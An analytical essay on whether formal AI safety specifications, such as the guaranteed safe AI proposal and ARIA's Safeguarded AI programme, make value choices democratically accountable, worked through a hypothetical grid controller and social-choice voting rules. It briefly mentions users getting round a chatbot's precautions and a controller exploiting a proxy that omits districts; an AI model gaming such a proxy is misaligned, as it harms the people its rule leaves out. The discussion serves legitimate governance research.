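# Do formal AI safety specifications make value choices more or less democratically accountable?

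## What a formal safety specification is, and what accountability for it requires

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects or behaviours of a system are acceptable, precise enough for a computer to check. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write such statements, for example that a robot must not collide with anything or that a drone must stay inside a safe region. Some researchers want much more general AI systems to meet such specifications. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out one such proposal, called guaranteed safe AI.

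A rule that keeps a factory robot away from a wall harms hardly anyone's interests, but a rule for a system that distributes risks and benefits among strangers requires value choices. Facts alone do not settle these choices, because they trade one person's interests, or one good, against another. In a democracy, people who make such choices for others normally have to answer for them. People disagree about how writing the choice as a formula affects that duty. Some think it lets outsiders audit the choice, while others think it hides the choice in variables and cut-off numbers that only specialists read. Few formal specifications govern deployed AI so far, so much of the evidence comes from fields where officials and engineers have already turned contested aims into mathematics, such as organ allocation, census privacy and climate policy.

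### From an aim to a formula

Suppose an AI system runs a national electricity grid, deciding which power stations and batteries to call on and, when supply falls short, which districts to disconnect. Its owners give it one overriding aim, which is that it must not cause dangerous blackouts. Everyone can agree to that aim, but no computer can check it as worded. Lawyers would call it a standard rather than a rule, because its content is left to later judgement instead of being fixed in advance. A modeller has to turn it into something a computer can check. In this report, a modeller is anyone who turns an aim, a law or a set of preferences into variables, formulas and numbers.

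The modeller needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the controller's actions change its surroundings. It might track the grid's frequency (which falls when demand exceeds supply), the load on each line and the number of customers without power. Whether the equations predict the frequency correctly is a factual question that engineers can test against records of past faults, but deciding what else to represent is a value choice. If the model has no variable for homes where someone depends on a ventilator, no later rule can refer to those homes or protect the people in them in particular.

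The next term, "harm", is a vague predicate, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, because people disagree in edge cases about whether anyone was harmed. Modellers often use a proxy that is easier to measure. An obvious one here is customer-hours, the number of customers cut off multiplied by the hours they go without power. By that measure a one-hour cut for 100,000 homes is exactly as bad as a twenty-hour cut for 5,000 homes, though twenty hours without heating in January can kill. A controller that minimised customer-hours would also concentrate its cuts where few people live. If a fault forced it to cut off either 5,000 rural homes for ten hours or 100,000 urban homes for one, it would always choose the rural homes. How many people lost power, and for how long, is a matter of fact, but counting the twentieth hour the same as the first is a value choice. Interpreting "cause" also involves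 a value choice. If a storm brings down a line, and the controller could have prevented the blackout by paying for more reserve, somebody has to decide whether the controller caused it.

No grid can promise zero blackouts, so the modeller also needs a threshold, a number that marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, and a time span to apply it to. The aim might now look like this:

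P(H > 100,000 customer-hours within one year) ≤ 0.01

Here H is the total harm from blackouts that the controller causes, and the formula allows at most a 1 per cent chance, in any year, that this total passes 100,000 customer-hours. The probability, the period and the threshold are all parameters, values that someone has to set. Over thirty years, a limit of 1 per cent a year permits a 26 per cent chance of at least one year above the threshold, if one year's luck does not affect the next. If the 1 per cent applied to each day instead, a blackout of that size would be nearly certain within a year. The formula also treats 100,001 customer-hours and ten million alike, because both exceed the threshold. Engineers can estimate the cost of reducing the chance from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. Whether customers should pay that much more on their bills is a value choice, and the economist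 Maximilian Kasy makes the general point that decision-makers with data still have to take sides where interests conflict.

So far every customer has counted equally. A hospital probably should count for more, and people in a neighbouring country whose grid is connected to this one by cable don't count at all unless someone includes them. The modeller can attach weights, but someone has to decide what they should be. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) splits the problem of setting constraints for an AI system into three tasks: identifying the reasons that bear on a decision, measuring how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. Experts in ethics could do all three, the people affected could, or they could share the work, with the public naming reasons and experts adding any they think are missing.

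A survey of the public yields facts about what people answered, but the modeller still makes value choices about whom to ask and how to add up the answers. If the modeller asks households what they would pay to avoid an outage, rich households count for more than poor ones. If the modeller asks them to score outages instead, the scores have to be rescaled before they are added up, a step called utility normalisation. One common-sense method sets everybody's worst outcome to the same value, so it treats a freezer full of spoiled food as equal to a failed ventilator if those are the worst outcomes two respondents face.

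The verifier is the procedure used next to show that the controller meets the specification, relative to the world model. Its result may be a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Whether the proof is valid is almost purely a question of fact, but the proof concerns the model, and the grid may behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets the specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If that error probability is one in ten thousand per hour, the guarantee for a year of 8,760 hours drops to about 42 per cent. The true error rate is a fact, though evidence about it is often thin. Deciding how much error to tolerate before switching the controller on is a value choice.

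### Who has to answer, and to whom

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability more narrowly than ordinary use does, as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, whether formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. Accountability is democratic when those who make a choice must explain it to a public or its representatives, who can question the choice and change it or impose consequences.

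Britain's grid offers a real example that doesn't involve AI. On 9 August 2019 a frequency disturbance affected over a million customers. Since 2020, the grid's national security standard has required a yearly report on such risks, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026). The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, writes the report. According to NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report (FRCR)* page, the report gives the cost of securing the system and states which risks NESO will leave unsecured. NESO consults the industry on the report, a panel reviews it, and it then goes to Ofgem.

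NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) weighed risk against cost at a minimum inertia of 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds (inertia is the energy stored in spinning machines, which slows changes in frequency). It also re-examined a standing policy of not securing the grid against every case of several failures happening together. Ofgem sent the report back in December 2025, mainly because of the level of detail in the assumptions behind NESO's recommendations (Ofgem, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2025). NESO supplied more evidence, and Ofgem approved the policy in May 2026 (Ofgem, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* page).

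All of Bovens's elements are there: an obligation, an explanation, questions, a judgement, and the power to withhold approval. The place of householders, who lose power when supply fails, is less obvious, because the forum is an expert regulator and NESO's own consultation is with the industry. Voters are connected to the process through what Bovens describes as a chain of delegation, which runs from voters to parliament, then to ministers, and then to officials and more or less independent agencies. Accountability has to run back up the same chain, and at each link somebody has to understand what the link below has done.

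Another weakness of the chain is that outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Formal specifications seem especially prone to this. In the imaginary grid, an engineer picked the variables, a consultant proposed customer-hours, a ministry chose the 1 per cent and a software supplier assumed the error rate, so each can truthfully say that someone else decided how long a village might go without power.

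People therefore use "accountability" for several different things. Publishing a choice means putting the formula where anyone can find it. Bovens counts that openness as only a precondition of accountability, because it does not by itself bring scrutiny from any particular forum. Understanding the choice takes more, because a reader of the blackout formula has to work out that customer-hours favour the cities, which is not stated in the formula. Contesting the choice requires a forum with a duty to listen and the standing to demand reasons, and changing it requires a forum whose verdict binds the modeller. Bovens classes public consultation before the decision as participation rather than accountability, since those consulted cannot call anyone to account afterwards.

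People do not always gain these abilities in that order. In 2020, after the pandemic led to the cancellation of school exams, the British government used an algorithm to produce pupils' grades. It gave most weight to each school's past grades, so it marked down strong pupils at weak schools. Small classes, which are common in private schools, escaped this. After a few days of uproar, ministers abandoned the results and awarded the grades that teachers had predicted. Pupils could object without studying the formula because they could see their grades. But in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the economist Diane Coyle notes that the government had not publicly stated beforehand that it aimed to prevent grade inflation. Had it done so, statisticians might have warned of what would follow. Protest after the event can correct a grade, but it does much less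 for someone whose ventilator has stopped.

### Does a formula expose value choices or bury them?

Coyle's work also supports the hopeful view. Coyle and Weller (2020) argue in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges* that because users of a machine-learning system have to specify what it optimises, policy-makers who adopt such systems and have to explain them must be more explicit about their objectives, and so about their political choices. This exposes trade-offs that used to stay implicit, and the public may have to debate the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues extend the argument to AI safety. Outside observers and regulators can audit and discuss a concrete specification, much as regulators in other safety-critical industries can challenge the assumptions behind a developer's claim that a plant is safe enough.

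The argument is strongest when the formula is compared with what it replaces. A grid without a written rule still has an order in which districts lose power, but that order may exist only in the habits of control room staff, where nobody can recalculate it. With the blackout formula, a rural council could calculate how its villages would fare, show the result to a parliamentary committee and propose a different weight. Two auditors using the formula would get the same answer, even if they disagreed on other matters.

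Coyle and Weller argue that technical explanation will often work only where the organisation using the system is trustworthy and accountable. In her Brookings essay, Coyle adds that political compromise often depends on leaving aims unstated. People who disagree over whether prison exists for retribution or for rehabilitation may still agree on sentencing guidelines, and a system that needs an explicit objective reopens that disagreement. She accepts that this may be good for democracy in the long run, but says it would be uncomfortable. It also gives officials a motive to let the modeller settle the matter quietly.

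Critics of formalisation worry about value choices being settled quietly in this way. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) observe that the choices that frame a machine-learning problem are often implicit and depend on what opportunities and data happen to be available. They also argue that formalising a concept like fairness removes part of its content. Their example is the American test for discrimination in hiring. Under a guideline used by regulators, a hiring process is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of another's. Computer scientists turned this guideline into a formal measure of bias. In law, however, a rate below the threshold only begins the argument. The employer may then show that the selection test is related to the job and necessary to the business, and the worker may answer that a less discriminatory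 alternative would have served equally well. The formal measure keeps the threshold but omits this exchange of reasons, which is the part Bovens would recognise as accountability. Citizens also contest and redefine fairness over time. Writing one version into code favours one side, and Selbst and colleagues argue that "to do so without transparent process violates democratic ideals."

Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a choice of this kind in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, based on six months that one of them spent on the data science team of a large American company. A subsidiary sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers wanted better-quality leads. The business team took quality to mean that the dealer could finance the buyer. Measuring this required records of dealers' financing decisions, which few dealers shared. Credit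 scores seemed like a substitute, but the company had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as inconsistent ranges. Business analysts, drawing on market analysis and some word-of-mouth wisdom, then said that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of a loan, and a good lead came to mean one with a score above 500.

The change mattered to the people on the list. Matching each lead to the dealer most likely to lend would have given nearly everyone some chance, while repeating dealers' existing preferences. The cut-off might have pushed dealers towards customers they had previously ignored, but anyone below 500 might never have reached a dealer at all. Passi and Barocas find neither version obviously fairer, and report that the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of its system. It chose on the basis of cost, missing data and convenience. Their evidence is limited because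 it comes from one private firm, the project collapsed when the model did little better than chance near the cut-off, and nobody there was writing a safety specification. But the modeller of the grid would recognise the pressures they describe (a vague aim, patchy data, a number that makes the problem tractable).

The two views partly concern different moments. Coyle and Weller are right that a finished formula is easier to inspect than a habit. Passi and Barocas looked at how a formula is chosen, and a reader who found "score above 500" in a public register would learn nothing about the matching scheme the team had dropped, or why. A specification can therefore be easy to read and still hide the decision that mattered most. Whether it exposes or hides the value choice in practice depends on the institutions around it. To find out, one can ask who made the choice, where people can read it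 together with the alternatives and the reasons, which forum could change it, and whether it has changed.

For the British grid, NESO explained its choice in a published report, Ofgem reviewed it, and the number did not change. Accountability can still work when a number stays the same, because a forum may question a choice closely and find it sound, as Ofgem did once it had the evidence it asked for. An unchanged number is a bad sign when people objected to it and no forum had both the duty to hear them and the power to change it.

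## The guaranteed safe AI proposal: who defines harm and what the model leaves out

NESO has to state which risks it will leave unsecured and defend that choice to Ofgem. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want a similar discipline for much more general AI systems, along with a mathematical proof. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss its worst failures. They point out that evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. They look instead to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent a decade.

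*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also claims that its approach would make democratic oversight of AI easier. That depends on who defines harm and what the world model leaves out.

### What the definition requires

The main definition sets three conditions. The specification must encode "societal risk criteria", which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee. The world model must cover every future effect of the system relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

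An appendix restates this in symbols. Take a grid controller that must keep the probability of more than 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of unserved energy in a year under 1 per cent. Unserved energy is electricity that customers wanted and did not get. The controller's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action on the basis of what it has observed so far. The world model, m, takes the state of the grid and an action and returns the possible next states with their probabilities. It may return a whole set of probability distributions where nobody can defend a single one, for instance about how fast households will buy electric cars. The specification, ψ, gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1:

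ψ(π, m) = P(U ≤ 100 MWh in one year)

U is the unserved energy. The verifier calculates or estimates the score, and the system qualifies if the result falls inside "some permissible set", which for this controller is any score above 0.99.

The appendix does not mention deliberation, and the main definition calls for it only "ideally". An engineer working alone could choose 100 MWh and 0.99 in an afternoon and satisfy the formal definition as fully as a citizens' assembly that debated the figures for a year. Neither version requires anyone to publish the specification.

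That weakens the oversight claim. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the public cannot have a say over important AI systems while developers specify, train and evaluate them through opaque or secret procedures. A formula removes some of the opacity, but only a law, a regulator or a willing developer can end the secrecy.

### Raters, written rules and formulas

A fair comparison is between formal specifications and what developers would otherwise use, which is not a perfect democratic procedure. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of specifying safety from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would bring if it worked. Their ranking does not cover accountability, so the right-hand column is added here to show where a value choice about blackouts would be found at each level.

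| Level | What specifies safety | Where the value choice would sit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | In the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A pool of human judges, using their intuitions | In each judge's scores and the method of combining them |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Partly in the wording, partly in the AI's reading of it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | In the formula, such as the 100 MWh limit |
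| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | In the formula and in the networks |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | In the AI's drafting and the auditors' corrections |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | In a long text by a few specialists |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | In the encoding, with little left to decide later |

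Chatbot developers work mostly near the top of this table. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the current industry standard, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with that model. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, collect reasons to distrust the results. Raters without expertise judge by fluency, confidence and length, and people reward agreement more consistently than correction. The standard method also treats disagreement between raters as noise and averages it out.

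A more basic problem for accountability is that there is no rule to look up. If a controller learned from ten thousand such comparisons to sacrifice villages, that decision would not be written down anywhere. A council that objected could complain only to the anonymous contractors who gave the scores and the company that averaged them.

Rules written in ordinary language are easier to argue about, because anyone can read a rule such as "share unavoidable power cuts fairly between districts". Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, relies on such rules. In *The Specification Trap*, Austin Spizzirri (2026) objects that principles such as "be helpful" and "be harmless" leave the conflict between them unresolved. The model has to resolve it case by case, using a weighting that it learned in training and that even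 its designers cannot read. The public could therefore know the full text of the rule on power cuts without knowing which districts would lose power.

Far fewer people can read ψ, but those who can are able to work out what it implies for a village before the next storm. Part of that advantage is lost at Level 4, where a rule might cap the hours that any "vulnerable household" goes without power but leave a trained network to classify households as vulnerable. The formula would be public and precise, but applying it would depend on the network's contested judgement.

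Human raters can notice harms that a formula leaves out. A person who looks at a plan that blacks out the same village every winter is quite likely to object, even if nobody has told them that geography matters. Ordinary language has some of the same flexibility, since "fairly" covers kinds of unfairness that the people who wrote the rule never imagined, while a formula covers only what its variables can express. Such omissions matter more when the system optimises hard. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system treats it as a target, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

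Kazeev and Phan would go further than writing rules down. They want developers to hold AI systems to fixed minimum standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever raters prefer, and to leave the public to disagree about tradeoffs above that minimum. These standards would be explicit, but the public could not change them, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want a written specification so that the public can argue with it.

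### Harm compared with what?

The 100 MWh rule measures energy, so it doesn't have to define harm. A household robot or a medical adviser may need a rule against causing harm, which requires a definition that a computer can apply. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one in another appendix, along the lines of earlier work by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who is also an author of the framework paper.

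The definition starts from a causal model, a set of variables joined by equations that state how each depends on the others. With such a model one can ask what would have happened otherwise, by setting a variable to a different value and recomputing everything downstream of it. The definition adds a utility for each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a default utility, which is the level that counts as normal in the situation. An event x that leads to outcome o causes harm if both of these hold:

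u(o) < d, where d is the default utility

u(o) < u(o′), where o′ is the outcome that some alternative event x′ would have led to

Suppose a storm cuts off a village where a woman depends on a ventilator, and the controller leaves a mobile battery in the depot. Her outcome scores 0.2, but would have scored 0.9 with the battery. The second inequality holds, so whether the controller harmed her depends entirely on the default, d. If "normal" means the supply that a paying customer expects, d is 0.9 and the controller harmed her. If it means what would have happened had the controller done nothing, d is 0.2. Her outcome is then no worse than the default, so the controller did not harm her, even if it could easily have sent the battery.

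Dalrymple and colleagues describe the default as dependent on context and leave it to whoever builds the model. One possible default is what would have happened if the system had not acted. Nora Ammann gives an example in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme that grew from the same ideas, of a specification that limits the chance of harm measured against this baseline. The baseline is attractive because a system that blamed itself for every misfortune it failed to prevent might have grounds to interfere everywhere. English law treats people similarly, since a passer-by generally has no duty to rescue a stranger.

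Unlike a passer-by, a grid operator has customers who pay it to act. If demand exceeds supply and the controller disconnects nobody, the frequency falls and the whole grid may collapse. Almost any pattern of cuts leaves everyone better off than a collapse would, including one that always falls on the same village. A verifier that measures harm against doing nothing would therefore approve that pattern.

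Even if everyone agrees on the default, the modeller still decides which alternatives count. If the list of possible actions does not include sending the battery, no alternative is better than what happened, so under the definition there is again no harm. Someone must also decide whose utility scores to use, which becomes much harder once one outcome affects many people. Dalrymple and colleagues offer the definition only as a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

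Rules written in ordinary language involve the same choices. A rule such as "do not harm customers" also needs a baseline, but each reader supplies their own, and two readers may disagree without noticing. If a specification sets d = 0.2, a regulator can at least see that value and ask the reason for it.

### Two policies with the same guarantee

That advantage depends on the specification containing something to find. Suppose the grid serves ten districts of 9,000 homes, each home using 1 kilowatt, and the controller has to cut 90 MWh during a cold spell. If it shares the cut equally, each district loses 9 MWh and every home goes without power for one hour. If it cuts only one district, the homes there lose power for ten hours while the other nine districts keep theirs.

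If both policies always cut the same total, U has the same probability distribution under each, so they get the same score from ψ and the same guarantee from the verifier. After thirty such winters, sharing the cuts has left every home without power for 30 hours, while concentrating them, if they always fall on the same district, has left the homes there without power for 300. If one switching operation costs less than ten, a controller that also minimises cost will concentrate the cuts every time.

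The repair is easy once somebody has noticed the omission. The modeller adds a variable for each district and a second rule, for instance that the chance of any district losing more than 20 MWh in a year must not exceed 1 per cent. A plan that concentrates the losses then fails, while one that shares them among the districts passes. The 20 MWh limit is a new value choice, which the districts can now argue about.

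The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover the effects relevant to the specification. The original specification refers only to total energy, so the split between districts is irrelevant to it. A world model without districts therefore meets the requirement, and nothing in the definition would make anyone notice the omission. The modeller also has a technical reason to leave districts out, because a more abstract model can be easier to verify, though possibly less accurate, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. A model that records only whether each district has power has 1,024 possible states for ten districts and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

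To critics who doubt that anyone can model the world well enough, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and "a world model simply makes these assumptions explicit". This reply works well for assumptions that somebody wrote down. If the model assumes that electricity demand will never exceed last decade's record, an outsider can find the line, compare it with the data and object. But if the modeller never thought about which districts lose power, the file will not include a line saying that it doesn't matter. A reader could check every line, find each one correct and still miss the problem.

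The formal model helps someone who already wants to know whether it accounts for districts. Its list of variables is finite, so she can search it and get a definite answer, which she couldn't get by searching a trained network or a control room's habits. But she has to think of the question first, and the people in the district left without power would do so after the first winter.

Other tools in the proposal might prompt the question earlier in some cases, but not in this one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. This would reveal the gap if one candidate mentioned districts, but if both omitted them, they would agree on every split. They also recommend monitoring a running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate. Here the model predicted the total correctly, so events in the cut-off district would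 not contradict it.

### Specifications too long to read

At level 5 of the ladder, AI writes the specification and people audit the parts. Dalrymple and colleagues expect progress in AI to make good specifications easier to produce, since AI systems could propose and criticise them. They also expect AI to write proofs far longer than anyone could read, but the length matters little because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof. Specifications have no comparable check. A proof checker compares the proof with the specification, but checking the specification the same way would require a second, more trustworthy statement of what people want, and anyone who had that would use it as the specification.

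Ammann reaches the same point from the engineering side. As machines take over the proving, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people have to understand and audit these carefully. At a hundred lines an hour, an auditor would need 1,000 hours, more than half a working year, to read a 100,000-line specification once. Auditing it part by part is faster but can miss problems caused by how the parts interact. For example, one module might limit total unserved energy while another minimizes switching operations to spare the equipment. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they could send every power cut to the same district.

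*The Missing Layer* (2026), an essay on AI oversight, assesses the practice of turning human intent into machine-checkable form against four indicators of engineering maturity and concludes that it is not yet a recognisable discipline. The essay also offers worked specifications and a prototype as evidence that a buildable system could close the gap. Until something like that is in common use, a parliamentary committee seeking an independent opinion on a specification would struggle to tell whether a review was competent.

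Ammann's programme is funding better tools for this purpose, including software that shows auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If they work, a small human team could reliably steer and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents. That is a sensible engineering goal, but in Bovens's terms a small team auditing its own agents is still the actor, not a forum. The tools also determine what the auditors look at. If the AI that drafted the specification also picks the edge cases, it may overlook districts in both steps.

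### What ARIA funded

Some public money has gone into the democratic half of the proposal. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder that Parliament created to back ambitious research projects, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple led it at the start and Ammann now directs it; both co-wrote the framework paper. The programme originally aimed to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that would use world models, specifications and proofs to keep other AI systems safe.

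In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £3.4 million, a little under 6 per cent of the programme's budget, for work on "sociotechnical integration". Two to six teams would share the money over up to 18 months. A further £1 million would fund later studies of the technology's effects on society. The call invited economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists to find ways for representative groups to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk thresholds, and to bargain where their aims could not be reconciled.

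Under the call, domain experts would develop the world models and specifications, and stakeholders would deliberate about the specifications and the risk thresholds. A citizens' panel could therefore debate whether 100 MWh is too much without ever learning that the model does not represent districts. Ammann's 2026 thesis is broader, since it also includes helping stakeholders reflect on assumptions.

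ARIA also asked how to draw up societal risk curves for AI. Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries use these curves to plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. Like the 100 MWh rule, the curves don't show who is harmed. If two systems each cause one accident a century that kills ten people, their curves are identical, even if one system's victims are scattered at random and the other's always live in the same town.

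ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the six teams that won funding. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick leads a project that uses social choice theory to combine people's safety preferences. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI that follows the law. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute work on better formal models of society, and Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations works on the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI. A group at Birmingham and the German research centre CISPA studies how to verify AI safety while preserving privacy. Such verification could help a regulator check a company's system without seeing its secrets, but it would not help the public if the specification were also kept secret.

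The sixth team, Aviv Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation, works most directly on the democratic claim. On its *Adoption* page, the foundation describes the project as designing and coordinating deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications for advanced AI. In *Position: Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) set out a more general framework for democratic decisions about AI. They cite Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps. Exercises like these collect the public's views and principles in ordinary language. A process for formal specifications would also have to let participants question the modeller who turns their principles into variables.

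The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was little point in paying a team to build specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that strand and, according to Ammann, moved its £18 million to the mathematical toolkit. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. On its current *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

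The change makes it less likely that the oversight claim will be tested soon. The cancelled strand would have given its £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, and ARIA had hoped that the sociotechnical teams would devise decision procedures for that organisation and others like it to write into their bylaws. Those procedures no longer have their intended first user. Secure software also provokes less public disagreement than power cuts do, since almost everyone agrees that a firewall should keep intruders out. Energy dispatch is still on Ammann's list of possible applications, however.

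Ammann acknowledges that specifications contain choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences, and she treats accountability and contestability as open research questions. If the research succeeds, she writes, specifications will reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", and the institutions that rely on the proofs will have their own accountability structures. Only the second hope concerns accountability in Bovens's sense. Researchers could argue that the public would endorse a rule on reflection, yet never ask the public or give it a chance to refuse.

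### Keeping the specification open to revision

Spizzirri thinks closing a specification to revision is more dangerous than writing one. He combines three old philosophical problems. Data about what people choose cannot settle what they ought to choose. Some values conflict and cannot be ranked on a common scale. And a capable system changes the world its rules were written for, so the words in those rules change meaning. His example is an assistant that must obtain consent. Its users come to trust it so much that they approve things they would otherwise have refused, and "consent" no longer means what it did. Something similar could happen with the grid. A reliable controller might encourage people to replace their gas boilers with electric heating. A cut of 9 MWh that once meant an evening without television would then mean cold houses, though nobody had changed the formula.

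Formal guarantees make specifications harder to revise. A proof holds for one specification, so if the limit drops from 100 MWh to 80, the verifier has to run again. Dalrymple and colleagues see a benefit in developers being able to verify each new system at much lower cost once satisfactory specifications and methods exist. Lower costs reduce the temptation to cut corners, but they also give everyone who paid for the specification a reason not to change it. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless verified again. This helps more, because the expiries would provide regular occasions to hear objections, provided that someone re-examined the specification along with the proof.

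Spizzirri would not be satisfied with that, because he regards periodic updating as a series of fresh closures. He wants systems whose values form and change through continuing interaction with people, though he accepts that nobody knows whether this is achievable. Such systems might weaken democratic accountability, because a forum needs a rule that stays the same long enough to be questioned. Statutes are closed between amendments, but democracies can live with that because voters know who can reopen them. A system that constantly revised its own values would leave the rural council with no rule to contest and no official who had chosen it.

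He also concedes that closed specifications are often adequate for tools with a bounded task and outside monitoring, which fairly describes a grid controller. Much then depends on what counts as a reason to reopen the specification. If the yearly review considers only whether 100 MWh and 1 per cent are still the right numbers, the people in the dark district will have nothing to object to, because both numbers may be reasonable.

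## Combining people's preferences into one safety rule

The ten districts on the grid will probably disagree about the yearly limit for a single district. One with many elderly residents might want a limit well below 20 MWh, while its neighbours might accept a higher one in return for lower bills. A verifier can check only one specification, so somebody has to combine the ten preferences into one rule. Different ways of combining the same preferences can produce opposite rules.

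Markus Brill's ARIA project has worked out in detail one way to combine people's preferences into a safety rule. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to, given what its members think of each. One of their examples is an autonomous energy grid, whose operators must decide which actions the system may take without human approval. The paper uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, and calls the people whose preferences count "voters".

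Each voter scores every option, which ranks them, and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The result is a set of permitted options rather than the single winner of an ordinary election. The set can include every option or none, and the choice among them comes later. A safety specification is similar, since it limits what a controller may do without settling which permitted action is best.

### Three reasons to block an option

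The simplest reason to withhold consent is that too few people support an option. An approval threshold permits an option only if a fixed share of voters approve it. Dong and colleagues leave the share open, noting that some settings may require 90 per cent while 40 per cent is enough in others. They prove that approval thresholds are the only rules that judge each option separately from the rest and meet a few basic conditions, such as counting all voters alike.

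An approval threshold protects minorities badly because it gives a group either no veto or a veto over every plan. With ten voters and a threshold of 50 per cent, three voters cannot stop a plan that cuts off their homes every winter if the other seven approve it. At 80 per cent, the same three can block any plan on the list.

To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea that Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s, which is to give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 30 per cent of the voters can rule out roughly the 30 per cent of options that it likes least. They call their version the Disapproval Veto Core (DVC). Under DVC, a group S blocks an option c if both of these hold:

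share of all options that every member of S ranks above c > 1 − |S|/n

no member of S approves c

Here |S| is the size of the group and n is the number of voters. So three voters out of ten must agree that more than 70 per cent of the options are better than c. The second condition stops people from helping to veto an option they accept.

DVC ignores the headcount altogether, so an option that nine of ten voters reject can survive if they don't agree on enough better ones. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core (AWVC) fixes this by comparing the objectors with the option's supporters instead of with the whole electorate. If s is the number of voters who approve c, the first condition becomes:

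share of all options that every member of S ranks above c > 1 − |S|/s

If the other seven voters all approve c, the three objectors can block it only by agreeing that more than 57 per cent of the options are better. If only five voters approve c, more than 40 per cent is enough. An option that over half the voters reject always fails. Small groups gain little over DVC, since one voter in ten can be sure of ruling out about 11 per cent of the options instead of 10. Doubling everybody's veto under DVC would also guarantee majority support, but it would let that one voter rule out 20 per cent of the options.

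Consent is also hard to justify when a clearly better option exists. If every voter approves plan A and some voters reject plan B, Dong and colleagues would block B. They do this with the disapproval Smith set, which compares options in pairs. A voter counts for A over B if she approves only A, or if she approves neither and prefers A. The set contains every option that beats or ties each other option, either directly or through a chain of majority comparisons. Applying it to the options AWVC permits satisfies all three principles.

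### Naming who blocked an option

Dong and colleagues want an explanation for every excluded option. For each option, a "witness function" returns the groups of voters who block it, or nothing if the option is permitted. In the grid example, the record might show that a plan to cut power to the same district every winter was excluded because voters 2, 5 and 9 all rank the same eight of the eleven plans above it and none of the three voters approves it.

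This is an unusual kind of accountability, because anyone holding the ballots can check the claim in a few minutes. A supporter of the plan can also contest it, for instance by showing that voter 5 did approve the plan. The block is then lifted unless another group has grounds for one. Bovens's forum needs reasons that it can test, and this is one. The choice of DVC also has a justification beyond the designer's taste, since Dong and colleagues prove that any rule whose witnesses meet four conditions must block at least everything that DVC blocks. One of these conditions is that a group's right to block depends only on its own members' preferences.

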